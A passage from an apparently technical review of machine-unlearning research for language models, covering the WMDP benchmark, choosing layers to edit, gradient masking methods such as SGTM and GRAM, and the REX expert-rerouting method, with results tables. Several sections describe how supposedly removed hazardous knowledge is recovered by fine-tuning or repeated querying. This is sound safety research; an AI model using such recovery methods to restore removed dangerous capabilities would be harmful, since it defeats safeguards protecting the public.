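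The WMDP benchmark (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is the usual test for hazardous knowledge. According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), it has about 1,270 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. A model that knows nothing about the subject should get 25 percent right by guessing. Researchers usually report this score next to the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam used to measure how much general knowledge the model has kept.

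WMDP is a proxy. Its questions cover knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, but they don't test whether a person could build one with the model's help. A score of 25 percent doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a model that produces nonsense whenever the subject comes up gets the same score. Researchers have often recovered hazardous knowledge from models that had supposedly unlearned it.

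Most developers who restrict unlearning to a few layers do so to limit side effects. Some also hope that training the layers where the model stores the knowledge will erase that knowledge, whereas training the whole model may only stop it from giving the answer.

### Unlearning which sport an athlete plays

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case for choosing layers by their function. The study used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and a dataset of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football.

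Earlier research had divided this kind of recall into two stages, much as Meng and colleagues did. The lookup stage happens in early MLP layers, at the athlete's name. In the extraction stage, later attention heads and MLP layers turn the result into an answer. Guo and colleagues suspected that damaging the extraction stage would block the answer to only one form of the question, since the sport would still be in the activations, where another component could use it.

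To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from the activations after each layer. Accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of the other two models, so they chose the MLPs in those layers. They compared these MLPs with components chosen by causal tracing and by attribution patching, a faster approximation. They call both methods "output tracing" because both rank components by their effect on the model's answer.

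In one experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the models to unlearn the sport of every basketball player and keep all the other athletes' sports. The training prompts had the form "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". They then asked the same questions as multiple choice, with golf as a fourth option. All figures in the table are percentages of correct answers.

| Trained components | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
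|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

After unlearning on weights selected with attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport on the original prompt but still picked it from a list 77 percent of the time, so it evidently retained the knowledge. Training only the lookup layers made the unlearning carry over to multiple choice much better, but so did training the whole model. Results differed greatly between good and bad layers, but much less between good layers and the whole model.

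A model can pass this task by never outputting "basketball", because that is the right answer for everyone in the forget set and for nobody in the retain set. The 11 percent accuracy is well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, which suggests that the model was avoiding the word.

A second experiment doesn't have this problem. Guo and colleagues picked 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports and trained the models to assign each athlete one of the two wrong sports. Only edits to the lookup layers carried over meaningfully to multiple choice. They beat the other methods by more than 40 percent at giving the new answer.

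The researchers also retrained these edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at locations chosen by causal tracing regained as much as 63 percent of the forgotten answers, compared with about 20 percent for models edited at the lookup layers. But an appendix shows that edits to the whole model, to all MLP layers and even to random components did nearly as well on this test as edits to the lookup layers. Causal tracing was a particularly bad way to choose what to edit, which fits the doubts Hase and colleagues had raised about it.

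The evidence is mixed on whether output tracing fails because it picks the extraction stage. In a comparison on CounterFact, attribution patching selected 60 percent of the weights in the extraction stage's MLP layers and 9 percent of those in the lookup layers, which fits this explanation. Causal tracing selected 30 percent of the weights in the extraction layers and 36 percent of those in the lookup layers, so it didn't favour extraction.

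### Choosing layers for hazardous knowledge

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, applied layer selection to WMDP itself. Their method has three steps.

1. They run causal tracing on 1,000 general facts and score the MLP and attention parts of each layer separately.
2. They pick a few neighbouring layers from the middle of the region where MLP layers score highest. In Zephyr-7B, these are layers 6 to 9.
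3. They train only the last matrix of the MLP in each chosen layer, so that activations on the forget set point in a different direction from before.

Before applying each update ΔW, they also remove the parts of it that would affect the retain set. If k is the input that a retained text sends into the matrix W, the aim is

k(W + ΔW) = kW

which holds whenever kΔW = 0. Suppose every retained input has the form (x, 0). An update that changes only the weights applied to the second number leaves all the outputs for retained text as they were. Real inputs overlap too much for a strict version of this rule, which would block most of the forgetting as well, so Fang and colleagues allow updates in directions that retained text uses only weakly.

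The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning.

| Model | Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 63.8 | 43.8 | 58.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | Gradient ascent | 27.1 | 26.8 | 33.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 29.2 | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | KUDA | 29.9 | 26.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 74.2 | 45.1 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | RMU | 36.5 | 34.4 | 60.0 |
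| Qwen3-8B | KUDA | 28.4 | 26.2 | 68.9 |

Gradient ascent, which changes every weight, destroyed most of Zephyr's general knowledge. RMU and KUDA, which change only a few layers, did far less damage, but they also use different losses, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of location.

Two further tests separate these causes. In the first, Fang and colleagues made the task harder by filling the retain set with harmless text on subjects close to the forbidden ones. After unlearning, KUDA scored 55.5 on MMLU and RMU scored 51.9. When they replaced KUDA's filtering of updates with an ordinary weighted sum of losses, its score fell to 52.5. Most of its advantage in that test therefore came from the filtering, which has little to do with finding the right layers.

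In the second, they kept the method and changed the layers. Editing middle layers (12 to 15) or deep layers (21 to 24) did not remove the knowledge effectively, while selections within layers 4 to 9 consistently worked well. This is the best evidence that depth matters for hazardous knowledge. It would be stronger if the settings had been tuned separately for each group of layers, since Wang and Veitch showed how much a poorly fitted edit can distort such a comparison.

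Even so, the result doesn't show that layers 6 to 9 store knowledge about weapons. Fang and colleagues traced general facts because tracing takes two to three hours per model and the scores looked much the same on other datasets. The map therefore shows where this model's MLP layers matter for facts of any kind, and only the forget set determines which facts the model loses. Early layers may also be effective because more than twenty later layers receive the disturbed activations.

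*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) uses the forget set to choose the layers as well. It ranks each layer by

ratio = size of the gradient on the forget set / size of the gradient on the retain set

If these sizes are 6 and 2 in one layer and 10 and 10 in another, the ratios are 3 and 1. The method ranks the first layer higher because a change there affects the forget set more than the rest. According to the paper, after weights were compressed to 8 or 4 bits, models trained this way showed less of the memorized material than models whose updates covered the whole network or a fixed set of layers.

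### Arithmetic and other broad abilities

None of these experiments removes a broad capability. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *QR-Erase*, came closer by trying to remove arithmetic from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. They briefly trained the model on arithmetic and recorded how its weights changed. From this change they took out the directions that the retained tasks also use, then subtracted what was left from the original weights:

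new W = W − (change due to arithmetic, without the shared directions)

A second version subtracts only in layers where the change was at least as large as the average, which with 80 layers means at least 1.25 percent of the total change. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Arithmetic | MATH (harder problems) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.5 | 50.5 | 79.6 |
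| Gradient ascent | 8.4 | 22.5 | 78.8 |
| QR-Erase, all layers | 81.3 | 47.5 | 78.0 |
| QR-Erase, selected layers | 20.3 | 48.1 | 79.1 |

Choosing layers has a very large effect, and the effect was about as large when Lizzo and Heck found the directions a different way. This is surprising because both versions make the same subtraction in the selected layers and the first also subtracts in other layers, yet the model keeps far more of its arithmetic under the first. Changes in the other layers may partly offset the damage. If so, leaving those layers alone matters as much as finding the right ones, and a comparison with random sets of layers would help separate the two effects.

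The MATH score is also puzzling, because a model that could no longer add or multiply should do much worse on mathematics problems, but this one lost only about 2 points. It may have lost the ability to answer arithmetic questions like those in the test but kept the ability to calculate while solving other problems. Gradient ascent lowered both scores. Lizzo and Heck count this as collateral damage, but it could also be a direct result of removing arithmetic.

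The benefit of choosing layers varied across other targets. It was large when a speech model had to forget individual recordings, where accuracy on the forget set was 15.7 percent with selected layers and 52.5 percent with all layers. It was small when the model had to forget all of a speaker's recordings (16.4 and 19.3 percent), and also small for facts about invented authors.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, go further and argue that capabilities have a location although single facts don't. They reworded each of 1,000 facts four times and applied three localization methods to GPT-J. As Benz and colleagues had seen with the Eiffel Tower, the location depended on the wording. Two wordings of the same fact shared only 37.3 percent of the selected neurons, 32.7 percent of the selected layers and 7.2 percent of the selected circuit. (The paper's introduction assigns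 these percentages differently, but they are low in either version.)

They then looked for neurons that matter across a whole dataset. They split 1,600 grade-school math problems from GSM8K into two halves, scored every MLP neuron on each half, and kept those whose scores were far from the average. In Llama 2 7B, the neurons kept for each half overlapped by 96.4 percent and made up only 0.14 percent of all MLP neurons.

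However, 37 and 96 percent aren't fairly comparable, because the first figure compares two single sentences and the second compares averages over hundreds of problems. Averages are more stable whatever they measure, so two large collections of unrelated facts might also select nearly the same neurons. Li and Subramani found that almost none of the neurons that matter for one example belong to the set that recurs across a task, so an average can be stable even when individual examples vary a lot.

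Erasure is the test that matters for unlearning, and the evidence from it is weak. Before Huang and colleagues erased any neurons, Llama 2 7B solved none of the math problems and the 13-billion-parameter version solved 0.38 percent, so the models had almost no math ability to lose. Erasing the math neurons did lower performance at classifying film reviews as positive or negative by 37 points. Erasing neurons found with an emotion dataset lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on that dataset from 17.6 to 3.4 percent, while erasing random neurons barely changed it. The selected neurons are clearly important, but they seem to support several abilities at once.

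The training results are more favourable in that the selected neurons were enough for learning math, but the model could learn it about as well without them. After ten passes over the data, training only the selected neurons brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 25.8 percent on GSM8K, compared with 5.3 percent for training the same number of random neurons. Training all the other neurons, with the selected ones set to zero, brought it to 25.1 percent.

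### Random weights against the right ones

All these studies had to guess where the knowledge was, so a poor result could mean that location doesn't matter or that the guess was wrong. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ruled out a wrong guess by deciding in advance where the knowledge would go.

They worked with the individual vectors that MLP layers write to the residual stream. An MLP layer's output is a sum

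m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

where each v is a fixed vector stored in the weights and each m is how active the matching neuron is. The facts came from TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, a tenth of which served as the forget set. The experiment used two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

1. They trained the whole model on the retain set. This version has never seen the forget set, so it shows what perfect unlearning would look like.
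2. They chose 10 percent of the vectors at random from the entire model and trained only these on the forget set. Whatever the model learned about those authors had to be in these vectors.
3. They unlearned the forget set twice from the same starting point, once by training the vectors that held it and once by training an equal number of random vectors from the rest of the model.

Methods that make a model forget more usually also damage it more, so Lee and colleagues compared them at equal damage. They mixed the unlearned weights with the weights from before unlearning in varying proportions and found the point where the model kept 95 percent of its original usefulness. The table gives the forget quality at that point. Forget quality measures how closely the model's answers resemble those of the version that was never trained on the forget set, and values nearer zero are better. WGA is a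 form of gradient ascent, NPO treats the original answers as examples to avoid, and DPO trains the model to prefer answers like "I don't know".

| Method | Llama 3.1, random | Llama 3.1, right vectors | OLMo 2, random | OLMo 2, right vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | −10.33 | −10.00 | −13.88 | −13.77 |
| NPO | −9.45 | −8.56 | −14.19 | −14.33 |
| DPO | −13.26 | −13.60 | −13.62 | −13.52 |
| RMU | −13.75 | −13.64 | −12.95 | −13.62 |

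The right vectors did better in five of these eight comparisons, and in four of eight on a second measure that averages over all the mixing proportions. None of the 16 differences was close to statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). The largest gap in favour of the right vectors, 0.89 for NPO on Llama, is smaller than the variation between runs. With five runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but a large one would have shown up.

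Lee and colleagues also tested three published methods for finding the vectors to train, this time in models that had learned the facts in the normal way. Random vectors did better than all three on both measures and in both models. Two of the three methods compare gradients on the forget and retain sets, much as *Forgetting Only What Matters* does. When the researchers halved the number of vectors or switched to RMU, one of these methods did slightly better than random vectors on one measure but still did worse on the other.

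The override that Hase and colleagues suggested for edited facts could also explain this tie. If the vectors that hold a fact add 3 to the right answer's score, unlearning can reduce that 3 to zero or train other vectors to add −3. Lee and colleagues also trained each MLP layer to reproduce the outputs it would have had without the forget set, and training random vectors worked about as well as training the right ones.

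But a cancelled fact is still in the weights, like the original facts after ROME edits, and disturbing the cancelling vectors could bring it back. Lee and colleagues measured the models' answers and didn't try to restore the facts afterwards. They showed that suppressing a fact works equally well from either place, but not whether the fact is equally hard to recover in both cases.

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) located vectors for hundreds of specific concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model was running. Ablating the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attempts to extract it. This supports using location to guide unlearning, but it requires knowing which vectors to ablate. *Mechanistic Unlearning* points out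 that the same team had tried to unlearn the knowledge in these vectors without being told where they were, and had not found a method that worked.

The experiment by Lee and colleagues is also somewhat artificial, because it used late training to confine facts to a random tenth of the vectors. Those facts may behave differently from facts learned during ordinary training. The study also left out attention heads. *LACUNA* (2026) builds a finer-grained test of the same kind by placing knowledge in individual weights.

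### Why the studies disagree

Fang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues tested location at different scales, which may be why their results seem to contradict each other. Fang and colleagues tested layers 6 to 9 and layers 21 to 24, which are at different depths. Lee and colleagues drew both their sets of vectors at random from the whole model, so each set was spread over all the layers. It may well be that the choice of layers to train matters and the choice of vectors within them hardly does. Someone could settle this by planting the forget set in early layers and comparing unlearning there with unlearning in late layers.

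The experiments also used different measures. In the sports experiment, attribution patching looked perfect on the original prompt and failed only on multiple choice. Lee and colleagues tested how well the models could reproduce the answers to the TOFU questions, and none of their tests changed the format as much. If the right vectors have an advantage that appears only when the question format changes, their experiment would not have shown it.

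Even the same method on the same model can give different results. In Fang and colleagues' hands, RMU brought Llama 3.1 8B's average WMDP score down from 48.8 to 27.7 percent and cost it 5 points on MMLU. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, score models by

combined score = (share of hazardous knowledge removed) × (share of general knowledge kept)

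with both shares corrected for guessing. By this formula, Fang and colleagues' figures amount to a rise from about 0.35 to 0.43. When Atil and colleagues ran RMU on Llama 3.1 8B themselves, the score stayed at 0.29. Their own method for hazardous knowledge beat RMU on the three other models, but on Llama it scored 0.00, which on this scale means that the model's general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing. Differences of this size between two implementations are larger than many of the gains that papers attribute to a better choice of layers.

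The right layers also depend on what the model should lose. Atil and colleagues argue that hazardous knowledge and toxicity (a tendency to write abusive text) need different treatment because models represent them differently. Earlier studies had found that information about a fact's subject is strongest in early layers, and that toxic language comes largely from later MLP layers. When Atil and colleagues trained a classifier for toxicity at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, most pairs of layers had quite different toxicity directions, with similarities below 0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical. They therefore gave each chosen layer its own target:

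forgetting loss = sum over layers of (activations · that layer's toxicity direction)²

This loss is zero when the activations have no component along any of these directions. It reduced toxicity by 6 to 24 percent, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the objective designed for hazardous knowledge.

Atil and colleagues then varied which layers they trained, and how many. Training one or two layers had almost no effect on toxicity. Groups of three or more worked better on average, especially if they included middle and later layers, and the choice of layers mattered nearly as much as their number. Fang and colleagues, in contrast, had found that middle and deep layers were the wrong ones to train for unlearning hazardous knowledge. This contrast is suggestive at best, because the two studies used different losses and Atil and colleagues didn't vary the layers for hazardous knowledge. The targets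 also differ, since toxicity is a tendency that a model can lose without forgetting anything.

Model size may matter too. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *FIT to Forget* that deeper models spread the target knowledge over more layers, so a fixed number of layers may be too many for a shallow model and too few for a deep one. Their method therefore trains a fixed percentage of the layers, such as 25 percent, which is 8 layers out of 32 or 20 out of 80. They give the spread of knowledge as a reason for this design but don't measure it directly. If they are right, results from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which make up most of the evidence, will understate how much of a larger model one has to change.

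Xu and colleagues also object to methods that edit only a small, fixed set of weights. These methods rely on the knowledge being all in one place, and the weights outside that set can restore it. The best number of layers to update therefore balances the risk of leaving knowledge behind against the risk of damaging the model.

### Locations after the weights have changed

A map of a model describes the weights it was made from. Those weights change when developers continue training, when people who download open weights train them further, and when unlearning modifies them. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that components migrate during fine-tuning, so a list of layers or heads made beforehand can be out of date afterward. The traced peak in Qwen3 moved after instruction tuning, which looks like an example of this.

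There is also some evidence of stability. Atil and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Du and colleagues that compared models before and after this kind of training. The places where the models stored factual knowledge stayed largely the same, as did an internal direction associated with truthfulness, but the directions associated with refusing requests changed substantially. If this holds generally, a map of factual knowledge should stay accurate for longer than a map of safety behaviour. The stability of factual knowledge is hard to reconcile with the Qwen3 result, unless the peak of a causal trace can move while the knowledge stays in place. That is quite possible, because the peak depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

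Fang and colleagues trace each model once and reuse the scores for later unlearning. This saves hours, but by the second round, unlearning has already changed the model that the scores describe. Xu and colleagues instead choose the layers again for each request, by masking one layer at a time and measuring how much the loss changes. They tested up to 300 consecutive requests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and report that their method kept the models useful and resisted attempts to recover the unlearned information better than earlier methods did.

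Later changes can also undo an earlier removal. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) reports that a fact erased from small models partly returned after unrelated cuts to the same models. The first removal may have cancelled the fact without deleting it, and the later cuts may have removed part of whatever was cancelling it. Self-repair is another possible explanation. It is unknown whether this happens in large models or with a whole body of hazardous knowledge. A developer who removes several things in turn would still be wise to retest for the earlier ones after each step.

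## Training knowledge into chosen weights so that it can be removed

The unlearning methods described so far start from a finished model, so they must either locate the knowledge or try to remove it without locating it. A developer who controls the training can instead choose in advance which weights will learn the hazardous material, then delete those weights afterwards. In small models, this removes a broad subject such as biology about as thoroughly as leaving the subject out of the training data, and it works better when some of the relevant text is unlabelled. It is less clear how well this works in large models, or how much of a dangerous skill someone could rebuild from the remaining knowledge.

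### Masking gradients

Ordinary training measures how badly the model predicts each next token (the loss), computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient masking restricts which weights these updates can change.

1. A person or a classifier labels a training text, for example as biology.
2. The model reads the text with all its weights, and the program computes the full gradient as usual.
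3. The program sets the gradient to zero for every weight outside a chosen group.
4. It updates the weights, so only the chosen group learns from the text.
5. After training, the developer deletes the chosen group.

Suppose a model has a removable weight of 1.00 and a permanent weight of 2.00. A biology text gives them gradients of 0.5 and 0.3, respectively, and the program subtracts a tenth of each gradient from its weight. Ordinary training would change the weights to 0.95 and 1.97. Masking blocks the update to the permanent weight, so the weights become 0.95 and 2.00.

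Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the general form of this idea. A program computes gradients backwards, from the loss towards the input, and the gradient at a component v is a sum over the later components u that it feeds into. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a number α:

gradient at v = sum over u of α(v, u) × (gradient at u) × (rate at which u changes with v)

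Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting an α to 0 stops the network from learning from the example through that connection. The experimenter can choose different values for each text, or even each token.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model so that whenever the next word was "California", the gradient could pass through only one of the numbers in the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most closely tied to that number included "Oregon" and "Sacramento", although the restriction had applied only to "California". They call this absorption, because the chosen part of the model also takes in related material that nobody labelled.

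Absorption is the main reason to prefer masking to data filtering, which leaves the labelled texts out of training. To compare the two, Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees, about a fifth of the total. They gave the model extra neurons, directed the updates from labelled forest stories to them, and deleted them after training. This worked better than filtering when the labels were incomplete, even after they retrained the model on 64 forest stories, but filtering was more robust when the labels were complete. Masking also made the model worse at predicting other stories, especially when they masked more text.

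Their explanation is that labelled stories teach the extra neurons about forests, and those neurons then also respond to unlabelled forest stories. Because the neurons already do part of the prediction, the other weights have less error to learn from. Results from a rival method, DEMix, support this explanation. DEMix gives labelled forest stories a separate module that is used only for them, so it can't learn from the unlabelled ones. Whenever any forest stories were unlabelled, deleting that module left the model better at forest stories than before.

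In a test closer to the real problem, Cloud and colleagues trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model and masked the gradients of 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", so that these tokens updated only 80 neurons in each of the first eight MLP layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then trained the model briefly on ordinary text, then on two virology texts. Its loss ended up 0.03 above the starting point on ordinary text and 0.18 above it on virology. The deletion had removed something specific to virology, but it had also done a lot of damage to the model's performance on ordinary text.

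### Checking whether unlearning changes the right weights

Masking can also test methods that search for knowledge after training, by planting knowledge in known weights. Checking a search method against locations found by another method would show only whether the two agree. Lee, Hwang and colleagues planted knowledge in whole vectors, and *LACUNA* planted it in individual weights. *LACUNA* continued the training of two open models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and the personal details of 1,200 invented people. It divided the people into six groups and let each group's details change only that group's own 5 percent of the weights, scattered at random through most of the model. With 1 or 2 percent, the models didn't memorize enough. Three groups then served as the forget set and three as the retain set.

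The researchers ran several unlearning methods and measured their localization precision:

precision = probability that a random right weight has a higher change score than a random wrong weight

The right weights are those that hold the forget set. Precision is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong weight, in which the method changed the right weight more. A precision of 1 means the method changed every right weight more than any wrong one, and 0.5 means it changed weights indiscriminately. If two right weights changed by 5 and 2, and two wrong ones by 3 and 1, the right weight changed more in three of the four pairs, so precision is 0.75. The researchers measured change in several ways, such as its size and whether it reversed what the planting had done, and used each method's best result.

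The table shows the results for email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model. AlphaEdit builds on ROME and MEMIT, MemFlex uses gradients to choose parts of the model, and SimNPO trains the model to make the original answers unlikely. OracleGrad simply combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, but the researchers specified which weights it should change.

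| Method | Right tokens, forget set | Right tokens, retain set | Localization precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 percent | 58.8 percent | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 percent | 98.0 percent | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 percent | 100 percent | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 percent | 100 percent | 0.915 |

SimNPO looks successful from the outside, since the probability of the right address had fallen to 0.9 percent, but it changed the right weights hardly more than the others. OracleGrad's high precision is no achievement, because it wasn't allowed to change anything else. (It presumably falls short of 1 because training left some of the right weights unchanged.)

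In a more informative test, the researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and asked for each forgotten address up to 200 times. OracleGrad leaked the fewest addresses, SimNPO leaked somewhat more, and the other two methods leaked many. OracleGrad also did less damage to the larger model, lowering its MMLU score by about 1.5 points in the email test, compared with 29 for SimNPO.

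Lee, Hwang and colleagues could have missed such an advantage because they didn't try to recover the facts they had removed. But the advantage isn't consistent across methods and types of data. SimNPO and OracleGrad resisted the attack equally well for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, and the larger model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex, despite a precision of 0.500. The two leading methods also use different training objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location. A more convincing test would give OracleGrad an equal number of wrong weights and repeat the attack.

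### Selective gradient masking

The planted weights in *LACUNA* also learned from ordinary text, so deleting them would probably damage the whole model. Deletion is safe only if the remaining weights have learned to work without them. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) train the remaining weights to do this using selective gradient masking (SGTM), which treats training texts in three ways.

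| Label | What the program does | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| To be removed | Sets the gradients of the permanent weights to zero | Removable only |
| To be kept | Switches off the removable weights while the model reads | Permanent only |
| None | Trains as usual | All |

Only texts with a confident label get special treatment. The removable weights in each layer are those of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the MLP neurons.

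The first SGTM experiment used a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. A language is much closer to a capability than a single fact is, although these stories use a small vocabulary. Some of the labels were hidden to imitate a classifier that misses some Spanish text. Filtering quickly became less effective when even a little Spanish slipped through, and SGTM left the model worse at Spanish than filtering did at every error rate above zero.

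To measure how much the permanent weights had learned from unlabelled Spanish, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on varying amounts of Spanish and looked for the one that did equally well:

leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to do equally well) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run)

In a run with 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, the final model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. The ratio of the second number to the first, called leakage, was 0.007. Filtering always has a leakage of 1, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed at or below 0.02 with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models. If that trend continues, the method will work well for large models, but the tests covered only models with 8 to 64 million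 parameters.

Absorption seems to occur here too, since unlabelled Spanish changed the removable weights much more than unlabelled English did. But the permanent weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so the size of the updates can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates matters.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

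In the second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Each article got a single topic, so biology content in an article labeled as medicine was not labeled as biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

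The table expresses each model's loss as the percentage by which one could cut an ordinary model's training computation and still match that loss, so a high number means poor performance. A negative number means the ordinary model would need extra training to match it.

| | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
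| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 |

SGTM and both filtered models did badly at biology. An ordinary model would match SGTM's biology performance after 1 percent of its training and the weak filter's after 5 percent. The models differed more clearly in neighbouring subjects, where SGTM kept much more knowledge than the strict filter while losing at least as much biology. The filtered models did better on other subjects because they spent the freed training time on them, while SGTM lost about 5 percent there (6 percent in another part of the paper). Masking out "Military and warfare" instead of biology gave a similar pattern.

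A strict filter could realistically discard harmless data along with the hazardous. According to Shilov and colleagues, the hazardous-biology classifier that O'Brien and colleagues proposed catches 98 percent of the relevant documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. Using it would remove more than 8 percent of the training data.

To test whether the biology knowledge was gone, they retrained each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it matched the unfiltered model on biology. The model unlearned with RMU needed 50 steps, the weakly filtered model 325, and both the strictly filtered model and SGTM 350. SGTM may have taken this long partly because it was a slightly worse model overall. When they compared it with filtered models stopped early so that all were equally good at other subjects, SGTM took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly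 filtered model. SGTM also relearned biology faster than the weakly filtered model at first, which suggests that some of the removal was shallow. Even so, it took much longer to relearn biology than the RMU model.

Masking every layer worked better than masking only some. Cloud and colleagues' original version masks some layers and lets the others learn from all the data. On the Wikipedia task, it balanced forgetting and retention about as well as the weak filter, but with the same amount of computation, its final losses were about the same as those of a weakly filtered model a fifth of the way through training. Versions of SGTM that left some matrices unmasked kept more general ability but gave a worse balance overall. Confining a subject to chosen weights in a few layers doesn't reliably confine it in the others.

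Strict masking also makes the full model worse at biology, which matters to a developer who wants to keep that version for trusted users. The SGTM model had a biology penalty of 85 percent even before deletion. Sharing some matrices and the embeddings, and enlarging the removable part, cut this to 30 percent but made deletion less effective, lowering the penalty afterward from 99 to 88 percent. The model seems to learn biology more easily when it can use weights shared with other subjects, though the larger removable part could explain some of the improvement.

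### Larger models

A follow-up, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., July 2026), uses a method called GRAM to put several kinds of hazardous knowledge into separate modules that a developer can switch on or off. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, calls filtering a "blunt instrument" because it produces a model with one fixed set of abilities. With filtering, a developer who wants one version for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and another for the public would have to train twice.

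Roland and colleagues report that a single GRAM model can replace several models trained on differently filtered data, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The largest is about 20 times the size of the Wikipedia model. GRAM's results were close to those of data filtering at every size. When labels were incomplete, GRAM outperformed FT-LoRA, a method that trains add-on modules, but Roland and colleagues say this advantage needs more study. They call the research preliminary, and Anthropic hasn't used it in its production models.

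GRAM and SGTM both require training a model from the start. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead tried to move knowledge that was already in a model. They used three open mixture-of-experts models, two of which have 26 and 35 billion parameters. Their method, REX, has three stages.

1. In each layer, they find the eight experts (the small MLPs that the router chooses between) that hazardous text uses most in comparison with general text. They add copies of these as new experts and weaken the originals.
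2. They continue training. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the old ones, with the new ones switched off. The hazardous knowledge in the old experts fades because nothing reinforces it.
3. They delete the new experts and use a light round of RMU to clean up what is left.

The table shows the percentage of WMDP's biology questions answered correctly, where random guessing would score 25%. "Further training" means training on 250 million tokens of general instruction data without the life-science parts.

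| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| REX, new experts put back after the cleanup | 80.8 | 61.9 | 71.0 |
| REX, new experts deleted | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| REX, after further training | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| RMU alone | 44.1 | 37.4 | 29.2 |
| RMU alone, after further training | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |

The second and third rows are the best evidence that the new experts hold the knowledge, because the two models differ only in those experts. But in Intern-S2, deleting the new experts before the cleanup lowered the score only from 79.4 to 64.3. (Deleting equally many old experts left it at 78.9.) The rest of the model could still answer most of these questions, and RMU was needed to suppress the remaining knowledge. REX never retrains the attention heads or the shared MLPs in its second stage, so any knowledge stored there should remain.

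The further training also favours REX in one respect. Jin and colleagues kept the new experts attached during this training and deleted them at the end, so the experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge that came back. This is sensible for a developer, but someone who downloads the public model would train it without the new experts, so the result doesn't show how well that model resists an attacker. Even with the new experts attached during training, Intern-S2's score rose by 25 points.

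General ability fell a little. Deleting the experts from Qwen3.5 lowered its MMLU score by 2.9 points, and the whole procedure lowered it by 5.2. Across the three models, biology and health questions made up 15 percent of the exam but accounted for 57 to 75 percent of the drop.

### Why planting works better than searching, and where it fails

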